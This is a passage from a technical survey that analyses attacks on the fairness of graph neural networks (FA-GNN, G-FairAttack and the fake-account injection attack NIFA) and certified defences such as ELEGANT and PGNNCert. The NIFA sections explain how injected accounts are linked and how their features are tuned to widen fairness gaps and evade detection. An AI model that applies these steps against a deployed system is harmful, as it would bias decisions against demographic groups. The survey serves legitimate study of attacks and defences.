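| Credit, GCN | 70.8 → 71.0 | 13.3 | 13.5 | 15.0 | 13.6 |
| Credit, regularised | 71.6 → 71.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Credit, FairGNN | 72.0 → 72.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Credit, EDITS | 71.0 → 69.9 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 7.6 |

G-FairAttack never lowered accuracy by more than about 1.1 points, a drop most operators would attribute to chance. It most clearly harmed the regularised model, whose ΔSP more than doubled on all three graphs. It also harmed this model more than FA-GNN did on every graph, though the difference on Pokec-z is smaller than the standard deviations.

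The effect on FairGNN is less clear. Its gap rose by 1.2 points on Facebook, where the standard deviations are about 2 points, and by 1.3 points on Pokec-z, where FA-GNN raised it more. On Credit Defaulter, the gap hardly changed.

The effect of the attacks on EDITS depended heavily on the graph. On Facebook, its gap was close to zero before the attack, but random links alone raised it to 4.7, so its fairness there was fragile and random links could produce most of G-FairAttack's effect. On Pokec-z, random links and FA-GNN left its accuracy and ΔSP unchanged to the second decimal, as would happen if the added links never reached the model, while G-FairAttack more than doubled the gap. On Credit Defaulter, G-FairAttack and random links gave identical results.

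G-FairAttack made the ordinary GCN fairer on Pokec-z. Zhang and colleagues explain that the surrogate is a poor model of this victim because it trains with a fairness loss and the GCN does not. They suggest giving the fairness loss less weight, but an attacker who doesn't know the victim cannot tell which weight to choose.

Graph size also limits these results. A gradient-based baseline ran out of memory on Credit Defaulter, which has 30,000 nodes, because it needs an entry for every pair of nodes. It did run on Pokec-z, so Zhang and colleagues probably also used a reduced version of that graph.

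### What an operator could still notice

All three papers measure concealment mainly by accuracy, but an operator can also monitor ΔSP, which requires only the predictions and the sensitive attribute. Accuracy requires true labels, which often arrive late or never, so an operator who records acceptance rates by group could notice an attack on fairness sooner than an attack on accuracy. However, many operators do not hold the sensitive attribute or are not allowed to use it.

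The changed links can also reveal an attack. In Dai and Wang's copy of Pokec-z, about 4.5% of links cross regions. If the same share holds in Hussain and colleagues' copy, it contains about 28,000 such links, and FA-GNN at a budget of 10% adds 62,000 more. The number of links between regions would more than triple, which a simple count would show. FATE's changes are less uniform, but they are also concentrated, mostly on nodes in the smaller class or the smaller demographic group.

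Such links are easier to notice than to remove selectively. Hussain and colleagues tried dropping links at random during training, either from the whole graph or only from those between opposite classes and groups, but neither method made the GCN significantly fairer. Kang and colleagues suggest learning a less biased graph before training, or choosing which neighbours each node averages over, but did not test either idea.

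## Certificates for the fairness of a whole test set, from 2023

A defence that stopped FA-GNN, FATE and G-FairAttack might still fail against a new attack, whereas a certificate covers every attack within a given budget. Before 2023, certificates for GNNs protected predictions, usually for one node at a time. In 2023, Dong and colleagues presented ELEGANT, which certifies that the fairness gap of a whole test set stays below a threshold.

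### Randomized smoothing

ELEGANT relies on randomized smoothing, which makes any classifier more stable by running it on many copies of the input with random noise added and returning the most common answer. If an attacker changes the input slightly, the distribution of noisy copies also shifts only slightly. The new distribution mostly overlaps the old one, so the vote can change only by a limited amount.

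For features, the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose a share $p$ of the noisy copies gives the winning answer, and the attacker then changes the features by a total length of $r$. The share that still gives this answer is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. With two possible answers, the winner keeps its majority as long as $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, a limit known as the certified radius. If 90% of the copies agree and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. If only 60% agree, it is 0.13. The proof makes no assumptions about the classifier, so it also holds against a white-box attacker.

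Links need a different kind of noise, because a link either exists or does not. The usual choice is to keep each possible link as it is with probability $\beta$ and to flip it with probability $1-\beta$. If the attacker changes one link, any particular noisy graph becomes at most $\beta/(1-\beta)$ times as likely as before. The losing answer's share, $1-p$, can grow by at most the same factor, so the winner is safe if

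$$(1-p)\,\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} < \frac{1}{2}$$

With $\beta = 0.9$ the factor is 9, and at least 94.5% of the noisy graphs must agree to protect against a single changed link. With $\beta = 0.6$ the factor is 1.5, and 67% is enough. The factor is raised to the power of the number of changed links, so four changes give 6,561 for $\beta = 0.9$ and 5.1 for $\beta = 0.6$. Heavier noise protects against more changes but also obscures more of the real graph.

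### Certifying many predictions at once

Older certificates check whether any attack within the budget could change a single node's prediction. A simple way to extend them to a test set is to count the nodes that pass. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, point out that this count is too pessimistic, because it assumes the attacker can use a different tampered graph against each node. Suppose ten nodes have separate neighbourhoods, three feature changes in a neighbourhood can flip its node's prediction, and the attacker can make three changes in all. No node passes the individual test, but the attacker can flip only one prediction, so at least nine are safe.

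Their collective certificate computes this number by finding the attacker's best way to spread the budget. For added features it solves

$$\min_{b} \; \sum_n \mathbb{1}\!\left[\, \sum_i b_i\, \psi^{(n)}_i < p_n \right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i b_i \le B$$

where $b_i$ is the number of changes at node $i$ and $B$ is the budget. The indicator $\psi^{(n)}_i$ is 1 if node $i$ can influence node $n$'s prediction, and $p_n$ is the smallest number of changes that node $n$'s own certificate does not cover. The sum counts the predictions that are certain to survive. On Citeseer this raised the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7 to 351.

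The gain comes from locality, since each prediction depends only on the part of the graph within a few links of the node. Added links can bring distant nodes into range, so Schuchardt and colleagues have to count everything that could influence a node in any permitted tampered graph. This can be the whole graph if the attacker may add links anywhere, which matters for FA-GNN because that attack only adds links.

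### From flipped predictions to ΔSP

A limit on the number of flipped predictions also limits how far ΔSP can move. Let $d_0$ and $d_1$ be the shares of predictions that flip in each group. A flip changes the group's number of favourable predictions by one, so the group's acceptance rate $r_g$ moves by at most $d_g$. Writing $r'_g$ for the rate after the attack,

$$|\Delta'_{SP} - \Delta_{SP}| \;\le\; |r'_0 - r_0| + |r'_1 - r_1| \;\le\; d_0 + d_1$$

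Certificates usually limit the flipped share of the whole test set, $d$, and do not say which group the flips fall in. If $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the groups' shares of the nodes and $q_{min}$ is the smaller of the two, then

$$d = q_0 d_0 + q_1 d_1 \ge q_{min}(d_0 + d_1), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d_0 + d_1 \le \frac{d}{q_{min}}$$

In a test set of 1,000 people, 100 of whom belong to a minority, a certificate that at most 2% of predictions can flip limits the change in accuracy to two points. ΔSP can still change by up to $0.02/0.1 = 0.2$, or 20 points, if all 20 flips hit the minority and go in the same direction. The same 20 flips in the majority would change ΔSP by only 2.2 points. To keep the change in ΔSP within 5 points, the certificate would have to allow at most five flips.

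The denominator is smaller still for ΔEO, which counts only true members of the favourable class. If 30 of the 100 people in the minority are true members, flipping the predictions for 20 of them can move ΔEO by 67 percentage points. A certificate that is good enough for accuracy can therefore leave a small group almost unprotected.

The collective certificate could avoid part of this looseness by weighting each flip in group $g$ by $1/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the group's size, and bounding the weighted sum directly. It would still combine separate statements about single nodes, whereas ELEGANT certifies a single statement about the whole test set.

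### How ELEGANT works

Randomized smoothing needs a classifier with a discrete answer, and a fairness gap is a number that belongs to a group of nodes. Dong and colleagues solve this with a yes-or-no indicator built on top of the finished GNN $f$:

$$g(A, X) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi(f(A,X)) < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi$ is the bias on the test set, either ΔSP or ΔEO, and $\eta$ is the threshold. The indicator takes a whole graph as input and outputs 0 or 1, so the smoothing theorems apply to it as they do to any two-class classifier. An attack succeeds if it changes the output from 1 to 0.

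The operator also designates a set of vulnerable nodes, and only their features and links can be tampered with under the certificate's assumptions. ELEGANT adds normally distributed noise to the features of these nodes, evaluates $g$ on each noisy copy and takes the majority answer. The first theorem, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published for ordinary classifiers in 2019, gives the certified radius:

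$$\tilde{\epsilon}_X = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_{max}) - \Phi^{-1}(p_{min})\right)$$

where $p_{max}$ and $p_{min}$ are the shares of the more and the less common answer. Because the two shares add up to 1, this equals $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{max})$, the radius from above.

To protect against link changes as well, ELEGANT adds an outer vote. It randomly flips possible links of the vulnerable nodes, runs the feature vote on each resulting graph, and takes the majority of the results. The second theorem gives the two budgets of the combined method. The link budget $\epsilon_A$ is the largest number of changed links for which the share of 1s in the outer vote provably stays above one half. The feature budget $\epsilon_X$ is the smallest radius $\tilde{\epsilon}_X$ over all possible patterns of link noise. A feature change smaller than $\epsilon_X$ cannot alter the result of any inner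 vote, so the outer vote stays the same too.

The two votes could be nested the other way round. Dong and colleagues put the feature vote inside because its radius has a closed formula, whereas the link budget requires solving an optimisation problem. In this order they solve that problem only once.

ELEGANT cannot evaluate every pattern of noise, so it estimates the shares by Monte Carlo sampling. In the experiments, it draws 200 patterns of link noise and 150 of feature noise and runs the model on all 30,000 combinations. A standard statistical formula then uses the counts of 1s and 0s to give a lower limit for the true share at a chosen confidence level. If the limit is one half or less, ELEGANT issues no certificate. On Credit Defaulter, the procedure took 214 seconds with a GCN, compared with 41 seconds for ordinary training and prediction.

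In the last step, ELEGANT collects the sampled outputs from link patterns whose inner vote was 1 and returns the one with the lowest bias as its predictions. According to the proof, the bias of each of these outputs has less than a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold. The lowest bias exceeds it only if all the others do too, so with $m$ independent outputs the probability is below $0.5^m$, or less than one in a thousand for ten outputs.

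This selection may account for much of the protection. To pick the output with the lowest ΔSP, the operator has to calculate it on the graph as received, including any tampering, and can then see whether the result is acceptable. The rule also ignores accuracy, so it would choose an output that put everybody in one class, because its ΔSP is zero.

### Results without an attack

Dong and colleagues tested ELEGANT on German Credit, Recidivism and Credit Defaulter with three GNNs: GraphSAGE, a GCN and the jumping knowledge network (JK), which combines the representations from all its layers. The table compares each model without and with ELEGANT, in percent or percentage points. They describe a threshold 25% above the ordinary model's bias, and the fourth column applies this rule to their figures.

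| Graph and model | Accuracy | ΔSP | Threshold for ΔSP | Certification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, GraphSAGE | 67.3 → 71.0 | 50.6 → 16.3 | 63.3 | 98.7 |
| German Credit, GCN | 59.6 → 58.2 | 37.4 → 3.5 | 46.8 | 96.3 |
| German Credit, JK | 63.3 → 62.3 | 41.2 → 22.4 | 51.5 | 97.0 |
| Recidivism, GraphSAGE | 89.8 → 89.9 | 9.4 → 6.4 | 11.7 | 94.3 |
| Recidivism, GCN | 90.5 → 89.6 | 10.1 → 9.6 | 12.6 | 96.0 |
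| Recidivism, JK | 91.9 → 89.3 | 10.1 → 6.3 | 12.6 | 89.5 |
| Credit Defaulter, GraphSAGE | 75.9 → 73.4 | 13.0 → 8.9 | 16.3 | 94.3 |
| Credit Defaulter, GCN | 65.8 → 65.2 | 11.1 → 7.3 | 13.9 | 92.7 |
| Credit Defaulter, JK | 76.6 → 77.7 | 9.2 → 3.4 | 11.6 | 99.3 |

ELEGANT's certification rate, the share of sampled test sets for which it issued a certificate, ranged from 89.5% to 99.3%. Each run drew 100 test sets, each containing 90% of the nodes not used for training or validation. Any two such sets share at least eight ninths of their members, so the rate mostly measures how reliably the method certifies nearly the same group of people and is weak evidence about a new population.

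ΔSP was lower with ELEGANT in all nine cases, though for the GCN on Recidivism the difference was far smaller than the standard deviation of about 3 points. Dong and colleagues treat the improvement as a by-product. They suggest that noise reduces the differences between the groups' features and links, and that selecting the fairest output excludes the most biased outputs.

The paper describes accuracy as "comparable and even higher" in all cases, but accuracy fell in six of the nine. Some of these drops are within the variation between runs. The largest, 2.6 points for JK on Recidivism, is well outside it, since the standard deviations there are about half a point. The GCN's accuracy of 58.2% on German Credit is also well below the roughly 70% that a model would reach by putting every client in the majority class.

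The thresholds are high compared with the bias measured for ELEGANT. For GraphSAGE on German Credit, the measured ΔSP was 16 points, but the certificate only rules out attacks that raise it to about 63. A lower threshold would give a more useful guarantee but would mean fewer certificates or smaller budgets.

Certifying one fairness measure also doesn't protect the other. When Dong and colleagues certified ΔSP, ΔEO rose in three of the nine cases, for example from 3.7 to 7.0 points for GraphSAGE on Recidivism. When they certified ΔEO, ΔEO fell in all nine cases, with certification rates between 80.5% and 100%.

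The links in these three graphs represent computed similarity, so results on real social networks matter more for link attacks. On Pokec-z and Pokec-n, ELEGANT lowered ΔSP in all six combinations and had certification rates between 87.5% and 94%. Accuracy on Pokec-z fell by 1.0 to 2.5 points with every model.

### Results under attack

Dong and colleagues also attacked a GCN on German Credit, with and without ELEGANT, and compared it with FairGNN and NIFTY. At each of four attack sizes, they changed links with FA-GNN, then used gradients to find and change the features most harmful to fairness. The table gives ΔEO for the three models without a certificate.

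| Links changed | Length of feature change | GCN | NIFTY | FairGNN | Within ELEGANT's certified budgets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 33.4 | 13.3 | 6.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 33.4 | 13.3 | 7.8 | Yes |
| 4 | 10 | 37.8 | 13.3 | 9.6 | Yes |
| 8 | 100 | 45.7 | 19.4 | 23.8 | No |

The GCN with ELEGANT had the lowest ΔEO of the four models at every attack size. Its bias stayed far below the threshold even under the largest attack, which exceeded the certified budgets.

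Dong and colleagues set a generous threshold for this test, 50% above the ordinary GCN's bias on untampered data, because this helped certification succeed under large attacks. Their other results put the GCN's ΔEO on German Credit at about 35 points, which would make the threshold about 52. The undefended GCN never exceeded 45.7. By these figures, every model in the comparison met the threshold under every attack, including the three without a certificate. ELEGANT's lower bias is an advantage in this test, but it does not come from the guarantee.

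Selecting outputs by ΔEO requires the true classes of the test nodes, which an operator does not have. Dong and colleagues used the predictions of an ordinary GCN instead. That model was about 58% accurate on German Credit, so the output that looks fairest by its predictions may not be the fairest by the true classes. ΔSP avoids this problem because it does not use true classes.

### How much tampering the certificate covers

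The certified budgets are small compared with the attacks in the previous section. German Credit has 22,242 links, so the largest certified attack, which changes four links, affects less than 0.02% of them. For a GCN on Credit Defaulter, the reported results reach a budget of four links with $\beta = 0.6$, two with 0.7, and one with 0.8 or 0.9, with no results at the next budget tested. The budgets are this small because the factor grows with every changed link. In the paper's copy of Credit Defaulter, a G-FairAttack budget of 1% of the links would be more than 3,000 times the four-link budget.

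Stronger link noise would raise the budgets, but the noise already changes a vulnerable node's surroundings greatly. In German Credit, a node has about 44 of 999 possible links. With $\beta = 0.9$, the noise removes about four of its links and adds about 96 random ones. In a graph of 30,000 nodes, the same setting adds about 3,000. The real links then contribute little to what the model learns about that node.

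Protection for features depends on $\sigma$ and on the number of samples. Even if all 150 feature samples agree, the true share that agrees might be slightly below 100%. At the 70% confidence level that Dong and colleagues used, its lower limit is 99.2%, so the radius cannot exceed $2.4\sigma$. The results on German Credit stay below this ceiling, with feature budgets of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for $\sigma$ of 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5. At 99.9% confidence, the ceiling for the same number of samples would be only $1.7\sigma$.

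Dong and colleagues used a confidence level of 70%, which is low for a security guarantee, to make trends easier to see with a limited number of samples. The level applies separately to each of the 200 estimates, one per link pattern, so many of them may be too high. The theorem also requires the smallest radius over all possible link patterns, but they used the smallest among the 200 sampled ones. The reported budgets are therefore estimates of what the theorem guarantees. More samples and a stricter confidence level would fix much of this but require more computation.

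The choice of vulnerable nodes matters as much. Dong and colleagues treated 5% of nodes as vulnerable in German Credit and 1% in the other graphs. The certificate does not cover tampering with links between two nodes outside this set, or with the features of any node outside it. An operator who knows which accounts are exposed, such as recent or unverified ones, could choose the set well, but if the choice is wrong, an attacker can tamper with parts of the graph that the certificate does not cover.

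ELEGANT certifies fairness only against evasion attacks, because its theorems assume that the GNN's weights are fixed. FA-GNN and FATE were designed as poisoning attacks, and smoothing at prediction time cannot correct a model that has already learned to be unfair. Dong and colleagues say that ELEGANT needs no retraining, and the proofs support this. In their experiments, however, they added a small amount of noise during training because it led to larger certified budgets, so the results probably overstate the budgets an operator would get for a model trained without that noise.

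### Certificates against poisoning

Poisoning is harder to certify because the proof has to track how a change in the data affects the whole training run. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, gave the first certificates for GNNs against poisoned node features. They describe training with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation that becomes exact for very wide networks, and turn the two-level poisoning problem into a single optimisation. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) used the same kernel for flipped labels. Its method reaches its limit at graphs the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer, which have fewer than 3,000 nodes.

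Another approach divides the data so that each change can affect only a few models. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, used it in their method PGNNCert. A hash function, which assigns each link to a number in a fixed but scattered way, distributes the links over $S$ subgraphs. PGNNCert trains a separate GNN on each subgraph and lets the GNNs vote on every node. Adding or deleting one link changes one subgraph and hence at most one vote. If the winning class has $n_a$ votes and the runner-up $n_b$, the prediction survives any attack that alters at most

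$$P = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - n_b - \mathbb{1}[a > b]}{2} \right\rfloor$$

of the GNNs. The indicator allows for ties, which go to the class with the lower number. With 60 GNNs and a vote of 40 to 20, the attacker must change at least ten of them. Unlike randomized smoothing, this involves no sampling, so the guarantee holds with certainty. *AGNNCert* (2025) offers the same kind of certainty for evasion, with changes to nodes, links and features.

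A second version of PGNNCert puts all the links that carry messages out of a node into the same subgraph. A fake account can then influence at most one vote, however many links it has, but changing a single link can affect up to two votes. ELEGANT's budgets have no comparable rule for new nodes. With the default of 50 subgraphs for node classification, PGNNCert can certify predictions against at most 25 changes. Its accuracy without an attack was usually within 5 points of an ordinary GNN's.

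In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), however, Gosch, Chen and colleagues found that PGNNCert's certified accuracy for link changes was below an MLP's on every dataset they tried. An MLP ignores links, so its ordinary accuracy is certified for any number of link changes. A GNN with a link certificate is useful only if its certified accuracy is higher than that. PGNNCert's is lower because dividing the links leaves each GNN with too few. On Cora-ML, for example, 7,981 links divided among 800 subgraphs leave about ten each.

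Gosch and colleagues repair the subgraphs with self-training. On each one they train a GNN, add artificial links between nodes that it confidently places in the same class, and train a second GNN on the denser graph. They choose the new links using only information in the subgraph, so a tampered link still affects only one vote. Self-training raised the vote's accuracy without an attack to between 70% and 80% in most cases, and on Cora-ML and Pubmed the certified accuracy with 800 subgraphs exceeded the MLP's for part of the range of budgets. With 800 subgraphs the method could certify a budget of at most 400 links, which is 5% of the links in Cora-ML and comparable to the budgets of published attacks. The method needs at least 60% of links to join nodes of the same class, and its link certificate does not scale to graphs as large as ogbn-arxiv, which has 169,343 nodes.

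The artificial links could affect fairness on a social network. If class and sensitive group are correlated, linking people whom the model puts in the same class would also tend to link people of the same group, which lets averaging separate the groups. The experiments used citation networks, Wikipedia articles and Amazon products, none of which has a sensitive attribute.

The certificates against poisoning protect each node's predicted class and don't measure fairness, so they can bound ΔSP only by limiting how many predictions flip. Li and colleagues report that on Cora-ML, with 60 subgraphs, 58.8% of test nodes are certain to remain correctly classified under any 25 changes, so up to 41.2% of predictions might flip. If the same share were certified on a social network with two equal groups, ΔSP could change by as much as 82 points. With a 10% minority, the bound would exceed 100 points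 and guarantee nothing. Guaranteeing a change of at most 5 points for such a minority would require certified predictions for 99.5% of the test set.

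## Attacks on fairness through injected nodes and features, from 2024

FA-GNN, FATE and G-FairAttack change links between existing nodes. Luo and colleagues developed the Node Injection-based Fairness Attack (NIFA), which only adds new nodes, such as fake social network accounts that an attacker connects to real ones. On Pokec-z, adding fake accounts equal to 0.15% of all users raised an ordinary GCN's ΔSP by ten points.

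### How NIFA chooses links and features

NIFA is a gray-box poisoning attack that injects fake nodes into the graph. These nodes have no labels, so the victim model does not use them as training examples. They affect training only through the messages they pass to real nodes.

NIFA starts by looking for real users whose predictions are easy to change. It trains a two-layer GCN and runs it 20 times, each time switching off a different random part of the weights. The uncertainty of user $v$ is the variance of the predictions:

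$$U_v = \mathrm{Var}_{i=1}^{20}\left(f_{\theta_i}(v)\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights left on in run $i$. If a user's probability of getting class 1 stays between 0.88 and 0.92, the variance is small. If it moves between 0.35 and 0.65, the user is probably close to the decision boundary. NIFA takes the most uncertain half of each group as its targets.

Next, it assigns half of the fake accounts to each group and links each account only to randomly chosen targets in its group. On the Pokec graphs, every fake account gets 50 links. Luo and colleagues describe this as the average number of links per node, but the average from their counts for Pokec-z is about 18, so a fake account there has nearly three times as many links as the average user.

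Finally, NIFA tunes the features of the fake accounts. It trains a surrogate GCN for 50 steps, changes the features for 50 steps, and repeats the cycle 20 times on the Pokec graphs. The feature steps minimise

$$\ell_{train} - \alpha \, \|\bar{x}_0 - \bar{x}_1\|^2 - \beta \, (G_{SP} + G_{EO})$$

Here $\ell_{train}$ is the surrogate's ordinary loss on the real training nodes, and $\bar{x}_0$ and $\bar{x}_1$ are the average features of the fake accounts linked to each group. $G_{SP}$ is the squared distance between the surrogate's average outputs for the two groups, and $G_{EO}$ is a similar measure computed among true members of each class. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the terms. The attacker's objective therefore includes accuracy, whereas FATE relies on the victim's training to preserve it.

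After each cycle, NIFA limits every feature to the range found among real users, so that a check for abnormal values would not expose the fake accounts. The attacker still has a lot of freedom, because a combination of ordinary values can be extreme. Suppose a model adds up 100 yes-or-no features, half with a weight of +1 and half with −1. Real users with random answers score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A fake account with a yes for every positive weight and a no for every negative one scores 50, although each answer is common.

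### Why links within a group can widen the gap

Luo and colleagues explain the attack through sensitive homophily. If a user has $N$ neighbours, $k$ of them in the user's own group, and gains $n$ fake neighbours, the user's homophily becomes

$$H' = \frac{k+n}{N+n} \;\ge\; \frac{k}{N} = H$$

Each fake account counts as a member of the group it links to. If nine of a user's 18 neighbours are in the user's own group, gaining one fake neighbour raises the same-group share from 50% to 52.6%. This higher homophily should lead to less equal predictions.

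However, the rise in homophily seems too small to explain the damage. About 95% of Pokec-z's links already join users from the same region, and for a user with 18 neighbours at that level, one fake neighbour adds only a quarter of a percentage point to that share. The features of the fake accounts probably matter more. They can make all the accounts linked to one region send messages that raise the prediction, and all those linked to the other region send messages that lower it.

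Under the GCN formula, if a user has 18 real neighbours and one fake one with 50 links, the fake account's message gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{20 \times 51}$, or 0.031. In the example with 100 features, this moves the user's score by 0.031 × 50, or about 1.6. If the real neighbours also have 18 real links each, the averaged scores of real users have a standard deviation of about 1.1. In this simplified single-layer model, one fake account can therefore move a user's score by more than a standard deviation.

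Results for two of the victim models support this reading. APPNP, which makes a prediction for each node and then spreads the predictions over the links, and SGC, a GCN without the non-linear functions, both used only direct neighbours in these experiments. A message therefore could not travel from one real user to another through a fake account, but the gaps of both models grew as much as the GCN's. Removing the rule that each fake account must stay within one group clearly weakened the attack, which is also consistent with this reading, since an account linked to both groups sends them the same message and cannot push them apart.

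FA-GNN adds links across groups, which lowers homophily. These links widen the fairness gap because each new neighbour also belongs to the opposite class. NIFA chooses links without regard to class and uses the features to bias predictions. In both attacks, the messages reaching each group push its predictions in one direction. Homophily affects how easily a model can tell the groups apart, but messages from either group can raise or lower a prediction.

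### Results on seven models

Luo and colleagues attacked four ordinary GNNs and three fairness-aware ones by injecting 102 nodes into Pokec-z, 87 into Pokec-n and 32 into DBLP. On Pokec-z, the GCN's ΔSP rose from 7.13 to 17.36 points, while its accuracy fell only from 71.22% to 70.50%. Results are averaged over five runs.

| Victim | Pokec-z, accuracy | Pokec-z, ΔSP | Pokec-n, accuracy | Pokec-n, ΔSP | DBLP, accuracy | DBLP, ΔSP |
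|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 71.2 → 70.5 | 7.1 → 17.4 | 70.9 → 70.1 | 0.9 → 10.1 | 95.9 → 93.4 | 3.8 → 13.5 |
| GraphSAGE | 70.8 → 70.1 | 4.3 → 6.2 | 68.8 → 68.9 | 1.7 → 3.3 | 96.6 → 93.9 | 4.3 → 10.2 |
| APPNP | 69.8 → 69.1 | 6.8 → 18.4 | 68.7 → 67.9 | 3.4 → 13.5 | 96.6 → 92.5 | 4.0 → 13.9 |
| SGC | 69.1 → 67.8 | 7.3 → 17.7 | 67.0 → 66.7 | 2.7 → 10.6 | 96.5 → 92.6 | 4.7 → 13.9 |
| FairGNN | 68.8 → 69.4 | 1.9 → 5.7 | 69.4 → 70.0 | 1.4 → 6.1 | 93.1 → 92.6 | 2.0 → 5.9 |
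| FairVGNN | 68.6 → 67.7 | 3.8 → 11.0 | 67.8 → 65.7 | 1.9 → 3.5 | 95.2 → 91.6 | 1.9 → 8.0 |
| FairSIN | 67.3 → 66.6 | 1.7 → 9.5 | 67.2 → 66.2 | 0.4 → 11.8 | 94.7 → 92.5 | 0.2 → 10.9 |

Both fairness gaps rose in all 21 cases, but some increases are too small to rely on. FairVGNN's rise on Pokec-n is about as large as its standard deviations, and FairGNN's result on that dataset after the attack has a standard deviation of 5.8 points.

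The claim that the attack leaves accuracy almost unchanged holds on the Pokec graphs, where the largest drop was two points, but is doubtful on DBLP. APPNP's accuracy there fell from 96.6% to 92.5%, more than doubling its errors, and an operator used to an error rate of about 3% would probably investigate.

A model's fairness before the attack was a poor guide to its fairness afterwards. FairSIN had the smallest ΔSP of all seven models on Pokec-n before the attack, at 0.39 points. Afterwards, its ΔSP was 11.82 and its ΔEO 14.6, both higher than the GCN's. FairSIN estimates a node's neighbours in the other group from the poisoned graph, which could pass on the attacker's influence, but Luo and colleagues did not test this explanation. FairGNN was more robust on Pokec-z, but it ran on a GAT while FairVGNN and FairSIN ran on GCNs, so the difference may come from the underlying model.

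The attack also worked when Luo and colleagues cut the victim model's training set from 50% to 5% of the labelled users. On Pokec-z, it raised the GCN's ΔSP from 4.9 to 14.4 points.

### GraphSAGE on Pokec-z

GraphSAGE's ΔSP on Pokec-z rose only from 4.29 to 6.20 points, and its ΔEO from 3.46 to 4.20, with standard deviations of up to 1.8. Luo and colleagues do not explain why the increases were this small.

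NIFA may affect GraphSAGE less because GraphSAGE keeps a node's own representation separate from its neighbours', so a model can rely mainly on a user's own features, which the attacker never changes. Another possible reason is that NIFA tunes the fake accounts' features on a GCN surrogate. The attack carried over almost fully to APPNP and SGC, which average over neighbours in much the same way as a GCN, while GraphSAGE can learn different weights for a node and its neighbours. Planning the attack on a GraphSAGE surrogate would help to separate the two explanations, since a fairness gap that stayed small would suggest that GraphSAGE's design is the reason.

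GraphSAGE is not always safe, though. On DBLP, its ΔEO rose from 2.8 to 16.7 points. By the paper's counts, an author in DBLP has about six links on average, so one fake neighbour makes up a seventh of the neighbourhood, compared with a nineteenth on Pokec-z. Zhang and colleagues also found that G-FairAttack, which they planned using a linear GCN, made models built on GraphSAGE less fair on a Facebook network.

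### Comparison with link attacks, and a replication

Luo and colleagues compared NIFA with the three link attacks (FA-GNN, FATE and G-FairAttack) and three accuracy attacks on a GCN. Each link attack was allowed to change as many links as NIFA's injected nodes had. ΔSP was 6.6 points on Pokec-z, 2.6 on Pokec-n and 3.3 on DBLP after FA-GNN, compared with 17.4, 10.1 and 13.5 after NIFA. On both Pokec graphs, FATE ran out of memory and G-FairAttack did not finish within three days, while NIFA took about two to three minutes on each of the three graphs. On DBLP, FATE left ΔSP at 3.6 points and G-FairAttack raised it to 6.8.

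This comparison favours NIFA in two ways. NIFA is allowed as many links as the link attacks, but it can also set the features of every new node. The budget, about 0.8% of the links on Pokec-z, is also well below the 5% at which Hussain and colleagues started testing FA-GNN. The comparison therefore supports the claim that NIFA is more effective than the link attacks at a small budget, but not at every budget. On DBLP, NIFA also reduced accuracy more than any of the link attacks, to 93.4% against about 95%.

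Figge, Gunneweg and colleagues replicated the NIFA experiments in *Reassessing Fairness* (2025), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They confirmed that the attack consistently raises ΔSP and ΔEO in ordinary GNNs while largely preserving accuracy. They could only partly support the claim that NIFA beats earlier fairness and accuracy attacks, because they had difficulty reproducing those baselines.

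Figge and colleagues also extended NIFA to sensitive attributes with more than two groups, and it remained effective. This fits how the attack chooses links, since a fake account can link to members of a single group however many groups there are. When they varied homophily, they found the attack's impact more sensitive in mixed and highly homophilic graphs. The starting level could matter partly because, under the homophily formula, a fake neighbour adds about ten times as much to a user's homophily at 50% as at 95%. They caution that their study doesn't validate every claim about NIFA.

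### Detecting fake accounts and limiting their effect

NIFA is harder to notice than FA-GNN because it adds links within a region, where most links already are. If each of a real user's links independently has a 95% chance of staying within the region, a user with 50 links has about an 8% chance of having none to the other region. A fake account whose 50 links all stay within one region is therefore not very unusual by itself.

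Luo and colleagues compared six statistics of each graph before and after the attack, including the number of triangles and the average distance between nodes. On the Pokec graphs, all six changed by less than 1%. This is weak evidence that the fake accounts are hard to find, because about a hundred nodes can hardly affect an average over more than 66,000. Luo and colleagues also plotted the features of real and fake nodes in two dimensions, and the fake ones didn't stand out. A classifier trained to find fake accounts would be a much stronger test, particularly if it also considered when each account joined.

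A simple defence was tested on Pokec-z after the attack. It removed the labelled nodes with the highest uncertainty from the training loss, in steps from none to 60%. The GCN's fairness gaps gradually narrowed and its accuracy changed little, but both gaps stayed clearly above their levels before the attack, which were 7.1 points for ΔSP and 5.1 for ΔEO. The incomplete recovery is unsurprising, because removing a user's label from training doesn't delete the link to the fake account, whose messages still reach that user when the model makes predictions.

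An attacker could also avoid this defence by choosing targets differently. Luo and colleagues tried a version of NIFA that targets the nodes with the fewest links instead of the most uncertain ones. It raised the GCN's ΔSP to 15.8 points on Pokec-z, close to the standard attack, and to 12.4 on Pokec-n, above the standard attack. On DBLP it reached only 6.3. They didn't test the masking defence against this version.

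They propose two other measures without testing them. One is to strengthen the flow of information between groups, which would counter the separation that NIFA creates. But adding links between groups without regard to class could recreate some of FA-GNN's pattern, and using estimated classes to choose the links would mean relying on a model trained on the tampered graph.

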